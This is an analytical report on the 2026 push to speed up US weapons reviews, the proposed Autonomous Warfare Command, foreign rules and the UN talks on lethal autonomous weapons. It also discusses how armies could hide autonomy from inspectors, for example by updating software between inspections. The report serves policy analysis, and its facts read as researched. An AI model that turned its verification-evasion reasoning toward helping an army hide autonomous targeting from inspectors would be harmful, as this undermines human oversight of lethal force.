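Hegseth's September 2026 memo on weapons against drones is the most detailed public example of how the Pentagon now speeds up reviews. It responded to a real threat, because unidentified drones had been flying over American bases in growing numbers. The Pentagon had caused some of the confusion about how to respond. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that, as of May 2025, the policy office and the armed services kept separate lists of the sites covered by a law on countering drones. The lists didn't match, so a commander might not know whether the law covered his base, and the resulting delay made nobody safer.

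Under the memo, officials must treat a delay in approving such a weapon as an operational risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a task force spokesman who promised not to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". Under the memo, officials must also use other services' approvals and test results, and grant temporary approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. ExecutiveGov reports that if an official doesn't answer a request within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

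Counting delay as a risk is sensible. Let $r$ be the expected harm from each day without the weapon, $T$ the length of the review in days, $p$ the chance that the review catches a serious fault and $H$ the harm that fault would do. The review is worth the wait if

$$p\,H > r\,T.$$

$p$ is tiny for a second review of a jammer that has already passed one, so even a short delay may not be worth it. A review of an armed humanoid can be worth a longer delay. Suppose, using invented figures, that soldiers lose 0.05 lives a day while they wait for the robot, and that a 20-day review has a 10% chance of catching a fault that would kill 20 people. On average, the delay would lead to one death and the review would prevent two. An official who leaves out either side of the inequality can get the wrong answer.

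Hegseth told commanders to weigh both sides, but officials must sign an explanation only when they refuse a weapon, not when they approve a dangerous one. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version of the memo dated 5 November requires officials to record a delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction". Over time, this difference is likely to push doubtful cases towards approval.

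The steps would have different effects if the Pentagon applied them to armed humanoids, which it hasn't proposed.

| Step | For a radio jammer | For an armed humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| No repeated safety review without a material change | Cuts waste | Cuts waste only if retraining the AI model counts as a material change |
| Using another service's approval | Mostly cuts waste, though a jammer near an airport needs a fresh check | Cuts protection if the new buildings or the people in them are different |
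| Temporary approval at "manageable" risk | Reasonable if the jammer can be switched off safely | Cuts protection, because soldiers and residents become part of the test |
| Legal review in about ten days | Probably long enough | Too short if lawyers must work out how the AI model picks targets |
| Reporting an official who doesn't answer in 30 days | Cuts waste | Cuts waste, as long as silence never counts as approval |

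The ten-day limit is less strict than it looks, because it starts only when the lawyers have the information they need. For a humanoid that chooses its own targets, that information should include a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that the robot shoots the wrong person in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters, testers need about 3,000 realistic encounters without a mistake. Ten days might be enough if the lawyers can insist on seeing those results first. But if a general can declare the file complete after 50 encounters, the military can use the deadline to avoid finding out whether the robot is that reliable.

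The September memo assigned a deputy general counsel for unmanned systems to coordinate legal support. Hegseth also removed that role from the corrected version, and the task force's own legal adviser now passes completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel. The armed services' lawyers still write the reviews, but the adviser works for an organisation whose job is to get the weapons approved. The Pentagon hasn't explained the change.

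The memo doesn't change the rules on using such weapons or allow compromises on public safety, according to the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the Pentagon's announcement.

The Pentagon also tightened its rules on AI-written code in the same month. Since 8 September, its software teams have had to treat such code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-written change to a function that affects safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A team that used AI to rewrite a humanoid's balance software would therefore need a person to approve the change. Teams must also record which AI models they used, which would help investigators after an accident.

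### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would take charge of the military's drones and robots, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). It would be the military's 12th combatant command, a top-level headquarters that directs forces from several armed services. A memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin work, and the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

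Trump can create the command himself, but he must notify Congress, and the Senate must confirm its four-star commander. The wide powers Hegseth wants over budgets and purchases may need a new law, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would create a similar command with more limited buying powers. But the House bill has no such provision, and the chair of the House Armed Services Committee has signalled doubts, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

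If Congress doesn't pass the law needed for the Autonomous Warfare Command, the fallback is for the defence secretary to delegate powers he already has, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). That could get the command started, but a later secretary could take the powers back just as easily.

A single command could improve safety, because it would see accidents from every service and could fix a fault everywhere at once. However, the Senate version would also let the command run its own operational tests, so the officers who want a robot would help decide whether it works. Congress set up the testing office in 1983 to prevent that kind of conflict of interest.

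The Army's follow-up orders call for autonomous combat vehicles, supply boats, scouts and obstacle-breaching systems by fiscal year 2028, but these first plans don't include humanoids.

### What Congress can see and stop

Congress has mostly tried to make sure it finds out about changes. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* gives the defence secretary 30 days to report any waiver of Directive 3000.09. He must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. The duty also covers any successor to the directive, so Hegseth can't avoid it by issuing a new policy under another name.

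But the law applies only to waivers, so it would not cover humanoids that clear rooms if the new directive exempted them from the senior review. The committees would learn of the exemption from the separate notice about changes to the directive, and might hear about a particular robot only in a yearly report. Neither law lets Congress block a weapon, though it can refuse to fund one.

On 12 June 2026 Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former marine, wrote to Hegseth about the 90-day deadline. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and which staff were still working on civilian harm. He also warned that an enemy might trick a badly tested weapon into killing local people so that the host country would close its bases or airspace to American forces. Soldiers have already fooled AI systems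 by hiding under cardboard boxes, so this is plausible. Even a government that cares only about military strength therefore has a reason to test carefully.

Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. Hegseth's office hadn't replied when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter, and no reply has become public since. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months. That is a reason to review the directive yearly, but also to be careful about writing details into law.

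The Senate committee's defence bill goes further than requiring notice. According to Liang, it would put the directive's review process into law and require that people be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a database of failures and near misses. The bill would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, restoring and strengthening part of what NSPM-11 removed.

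Humanoid makers would find some of these requirements hard to meet. Under manual control, an operator would steer the robot and take over its weapon, but software would still have to keep the robot upright. Recording the logic behind a target is even harder if a single AI model turns camera images directly into movement.

The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. The committee's Republican majority included the Democrats' text on autonomous weapons in its own draft. The House committee's looser version tells the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but lets it decide the details. Horowitz told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about the update, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but that Congress could make a difference by writing the human role into law.

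The Senate text would require the operational testing office to make sure that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding to about a third of its previous level.

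## Rules in other countries and the treaty talks, 2024 to 2026

The European Union, Britain and Ukraine, like the United States, have tried to get weapons to their forces faster. They have done this mostly by changing how they build, buy and test equipment, and have done much less to loosen the rules on what an AI weapon may do. At the United Nations, however, American diplomats have started voting against the kind of resolutions on military AI that they used to support.

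### Faster permits in the European Union

In June 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of laws, the Defence Readiness Omnibus, to help European companies produce more weapons sooner. The member states' governments gave final approval on 9 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Simplification* (2026).

The package mainly helps companies that want to build or expand defence factories. Authorities normally have 42 working days to decide on a permit, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament supports new defence readiness measures*. They can take up to 102 working days in exceptional cases, such as to resolve a risk to workers' health. If they miss the deadline, the company automatically gets its permit. National laws can make exceptions for a "grave risk" to human health or national security, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU defence laws promise speed, collaboration,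 and industrial growth*.

The EU rule approves a permit request if officials don't answer in time. This goes further than Hegseth's memo on anti-drone weapons, which only sends unanswered requests to his office. But the EU permit allows a company to build a factory, not to deploy robots. If a humanoid maker got a rushed permit for a battery plant, the plant's workers and neighbours would bear the risk.

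Member states may also exempt defence companies from some EU environmental and chemical rules. Committees of the European Parliament wanted to allow this only where demonstrably necessary and proportionate. Campaigners worry more about exports, and The Good Lobby's *The EU Defence Omnibus is now law* (2026) warns that new general licences for moving arms between EU countries could weaken democratic oversight. Governments might stop deciding on each shipment of armed robots individually.

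The package also lets the European Defence Fund, which funds joint military research, pay for tests in Ukraine. Since 2021 the fund's rules have banned funding for the development of lethal autonomous weapons that attack people without the possibility of meaningful human control. None of the reported changes affects that ban. A European company could therefore get EU money to test a remotely operated humanoid near the front, but not to develop one that chose whom to shoot and that no person could meaningfully control.

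### Britain and Ukraine

In a 2022 policy, Britain's Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". In November 2024 it added JSP 936, a directive that requires each part of the ministry to name a senior officer for responsible AI and to assess the ethical risks of its AI projects, including robots. "Context-appropriate" is about as open to interpretation as the Pentagon's "appropriate". The ministry can also rewrite both documents without a vote in Parliament.

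Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 proposed signing contracts for new commercial technology within three months. That target doesn't shorten any weapons test, but an army that has already paid for a robot may be less willing to wait for testing.

Ukraine has loosened its rules more than either, and with better reason. Before 2022, state trials of a new weapon could take years. Under wartime rules, the defence ministry can authorise a weapon for use after shorter tests, without formally adopting it into service. In July 2025 Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, began inviting foreign companies to send weapons for trials at the front. In return, the companies receive reports on how the weapons performed.

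Ukrainian soldiers die every day because of delays in approving weapons. Ukrainian troops also use the weapons on Ukrainian land, so Ukrainians bear most of the risk and the army hears about faults quickly. Neither condition holds for a country at peace that wants to copy the system. Ukraine still has a duty to review new weapons under Article 36, even with faster approval.

### China's narrow ban and its army's doubts

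China says it wants rules on autonomous weapons, but it has very narrowly defined the weapons it would ban. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 paper, it described "unacceptable" weapons as lethal machines that work without any human involvement from start to finish, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn beyond what people expect. A humanoid that cleared a house alone would fall outside that description if it had a working off switch. Hardly any army wants a weapon it can't stop, so such a ban would restrict China very little.

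In The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China may want to avoid committing itself while it works out what its robots can do.

The Chinese army's newspaper, PLA Daily, has published both warnings and enthusiastic articles about humanoid soldiers. In July 2025 three writers called for "ethical and legal research" on them, according to the South China Morning Post. They warned that large-scale use of humanoids could lead to indiscriminate killings and accidental deaths, followed by legal charges and moral condemnation. They also cited Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, fictional rules that forbid robots to injure humans.

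But an article from the same month, probably the same one, predicted that humanoids would move "from supporting combat toward primary combat", as Baptista reported for Reuters. Another PLA Daily commentary, summarised in OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots are leading the charge into ‘intelligent warfare’*, praised their tactical flexibility and deterrent value. After the robot games in August 2026, PLA Daily urged researchers to move robots from laboratories into military training faster, according to To Vima. The writers who raised legal worries seem to have wanted rules that would make armed humanoids acceptable, rather than a ban. Newspaper articles aren't policy, but an army newspaper probably wouldn't print the warnings unless someone in the army shared them.

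China's rules for civilian humanoids are mostly guidelines and standards. In July 2024, Shanghai industry bodies published voluntary guidelines that ask makers to protect human safety and dignity and to prepare for emergencies. Robots bought by the army fall under separate rules, which China's Product Quality Law leaves to the government and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. This exemption is decades old, so it isn't a recent loosening.

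China is a party to Additional Protocol I, so it has to review new weapons. But the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* finds that China's review process remains opaque to outsiders.

### What the UN draft would ban

The treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Between 2024 and 2026, the convention's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons spent 30 days in formal meetings drafting the elements of a possible agreement.

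The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. That probably covers a humanoid holding an ordinary rifle, because the robot's software aims and fires it. A government could still argue that the rifle is a separate weapon.

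Under the Geneva draft, a weapon can count as autonomous even if a person has set the parameters of its target. This is stricter than US Directive 3000.09. A humanoid that a commander sends after four particular gunmen might count as semi-autonomous under the directive but would probably count as autonomous under the draft.

The draft prohibits autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, attacks on civilians, and any use whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. Most of this is already illegal. The recommended measures go beyond existing law. States should limit the kinds of target, the area, the time and the number of attacks, be able to deactivate the weapon promptly, and confine it to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". Read literally, the limit to "military objects" would rule out a humanoid that chooses which fighters to shoot, since people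 aren't objects. However, the draft only recommends these measures, and it provides for no inspections.

### The cuts of September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report in early September 2026, after the United States and Russia insisted on weakening it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The two countries' diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors on the last day, according to a Washington Post investigation retold in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. At a meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained of fundamental last-minute changes by "a few delegations", as recorded in the UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

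The deleted or missing parts matter a lot for a robot whose maker keeps changing its software.

| Missing from the final text | What it could have meant for an armed humanoid |
|---|---|
| Predictable and reliable operation | The army would need evidence of how often the robot shoots the wrong person |
| Explainable and traceable decisions | Investigators could find out why it fired |
| Human review of certain targets that AI identifies | A person would check those targets before the robot attacked |
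| Legal review of modified weapons | Retraining the AI model could require a new review |
| Limits on a weapon changing its own mission | A robot sent to search one house couldn't decide to continue next door |

France's delegate listed the last two among the subjects that experts still had to work on. The ICRC (2026) had argued in August that the clause on predictability and reliability would put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

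Russia's delegate said that he saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. A weaker agreement that the biggest military powers have joined may restrain more weapons than a strict one they ignore. But American diplomats refused to promise other countries that systems would be traceable and reliable, even though the Pentagon's AI principles already require this of its own staff. The final text still requires human control and judgment in complying with the law of war.

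### How countries voted

UN General Assembly votes on autonomous weapons have been lopsided. The UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records the 2023 vote in the disarmament committee, and Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* names the three countries that voted against in 2024.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
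| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the third. The 2023 resolution mainly asked for countries' views, while the 2026 one called for negotiations, which Washington might also have opposed in 2023.

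Another resolution, from December 2025, is better evidence that American policy changed. The General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal discussions on military AI, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States voted no, a year after supporting a similar text. Because informal discussions can't stop a country from building robots, the vote seems to reflect a general dislike of international rule-making on AI.

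On the same day, Britain, France, Russia and the United States were among nine countries that voted against a demand for human control over nuclear command systems. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to launch nuclear missiles, so the vote doesn't show that Britain or France wants machines to make those decisions. They may have preferred to make that promise in their own words.

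### REAIM without the United States and China

The REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits produce non-binding declarations. The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed the declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI*. The list of signatories in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not on it.

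More than 50 countries endorsed the first summit's document in 2023 and more than 60 endorsed the second in 2024, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute. The United States endorsed both documents, and China endorsed the first. The later decline in endorsements may have had as much to do with relations between allies as with military AI. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reported that tensions between Washington and its European allies made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements.

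### The review conference of November 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. By September, 76 countries supported negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, about 55% of its members, but a majority was not enough to start negotiations under the convention.

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda by objecting to the participation of observers, including the EU and campaign groups. Seven countries, not led by any major military power, proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The United States suggested five years of work on a non-binding document. Early on 21 November, the conference agreed to spend two years "elaborating" an instrument, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story published by WFTV.

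The expert group will recommend whether that instrument should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while the ICRC said that countries had missed an opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because the group has a text and a deadline for the first time, but Russia or the United States can still block the result in 2028.

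Countries other than Russia also created obstacles in the treaty talks. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, says that diplomats accused Russia of bad faith but thought the Americans were looking for a compromise. It lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding deal, but also says that European countries were open to a new protocol. France's delegate had said in September that France could accept a mandate to negotiate, so its position was probably more flexible than that list implies.

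### How an agreement could reduce the pressure

Two armies in the prisoner's dilemma over testing would both gain from a deal to keep testing, but each could gain more by secretly breaking it.

Let $g$ be what an army gains by breaking the deal, $d$ the chance that others detect it, and $L$ what it loses if they do, for instance because its rival stops testing too or other countries stop selling it parts. Keeping the deal pays if

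$$d\,L > g.$$

If a country gains 1 by cheating and loses 5 if caught, the agreement holds as long as the chance of detection is above 20%. If the chance is only 2%, the loss has to be more than 50. An agreement can therefore work by reducing the gain from cheating, increasing the loss from getting caught or making cheating easier to detect.

Much of the American argument for speed is about China, so an agreement between just the United States and China could remove more of the pressure to move quickly than a treaty among states that don't build armed robots. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Antena 3 reports that American officials said Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons in the week of the Geneva conference, but neither country has announced an agreement on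 those weapons.

### Why inspectors can't see autonomy

Autonomy is hard to inspect because it depends on software, whereas inspectors can count missiles because they are large, expensive and hard to hide. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that autonomous weapons are defined by what they do, not by how they look.

Suppose an inspector visits a barracks on Monday and finds 50 humanoids that can fire only after an operator approves the target. On Tuesday the army installs an update that removes the approval step. The update can take minutes and doesn't change how the robots look. The army can reinstall the old version before the next visit.

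The inspector could ask to read the software, but few armies would agree, because the code would reveal how to jam or hack the robot. Reading it might not help much if a single AI model runs the robot, because nobody can tell from the model's billions of numbers what the robot will do in a dark room.

A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the software, could show that a robot still runs the version that inspectors approved. But the inspectors would have to trust the computer that reports the fingerprint, and the army could hide other robots from them. On a tracked vehicle with a fixed gun, inspectors could fit a sealed lock that blocks the trigger until an operator sends a code. This works less well on a humanoid because it can put down the locked rifle and pick up another.

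A robot that keeps choosing new targets after the enemy has jammed its radio link is probably autonomous. But it might have a second link that the enemy missed, or its operator might have selected those targets earlier. A News notes that public information often doesn't settle how far a person was involved in a particular attack. The enemy who reports the attack also has a reason to lie.

Some limits would be easier to check, such as a ban on armed humanoids within a certain distance of a border or a cap on their number. An army could also keep tamper-resistant records of who approved each shot and show them to investigators after a suspicious death. The records would make it harder for one unit to switch off the approval step without its commanders noticing, though they wouldn't stop a government that had decided to cheat.

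### Do rules bind only those who keep them?

Opponents of a treaty argue that careful countries would obey it while their enemies ignored it. Recent withdrawals from the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines give this argument some support. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left that treaty, which Russia never joined. A Reuters story carried by ThePrint links their withdrawals to Russian threats. These countries had followed the ban for years before deciding they couldn't keep doing so while Russia didn't.

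The ban on blinding lasers is the best counterexample. In 1995 a Chinese company was offering a portable laser that could blind people, and the United States was developing one for use with a rifle. That year the parties to the same convention banned lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and the Pentagon cancelled its weapon. The ban does not provide for inspections, yet no army is known to have adopted such lasers as standard weapons since.

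The ban on blinding lasers shows that governments can prohibit a weapon before it spreads, with the major powers' agreement and without inspectors. But blinding lasers were easier to give up than autonomy would be. Armies had other ways to stop an enemy soldier, and they kept lasers for measuring distances and disabling sensors. They have fewer substitutes for a robot that can work without a radio link. Breaches of a ban on autonomy would also be harder to detect, because a bullet wound looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target, while doctors can recognise a laser injury.

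The landmine treaty shows how a ban can work without the major powers. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts landmines but doesn't ban them completely, as CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* explains, so in 1997 supporters of a full ban made a separate treaty. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and similar explosives still fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, although clearance work and the end of some wars also helped. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also make a separate one if the Geneva talks fail. Such a treaty wouldn't bind the American or Chinese army, but it could stop companies in member countries from supplying parts for their armed humanoids.

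One advantage of a treaty over a domestic policy is that it can require countries to give notice before they withdraw. A country that leaves the landmine treaty has to tell the other parties, give its reasons and wait six months, or longer if it is at war. A defence ministry that secretly waives its own review of an armed robot may give its rivals no warning.
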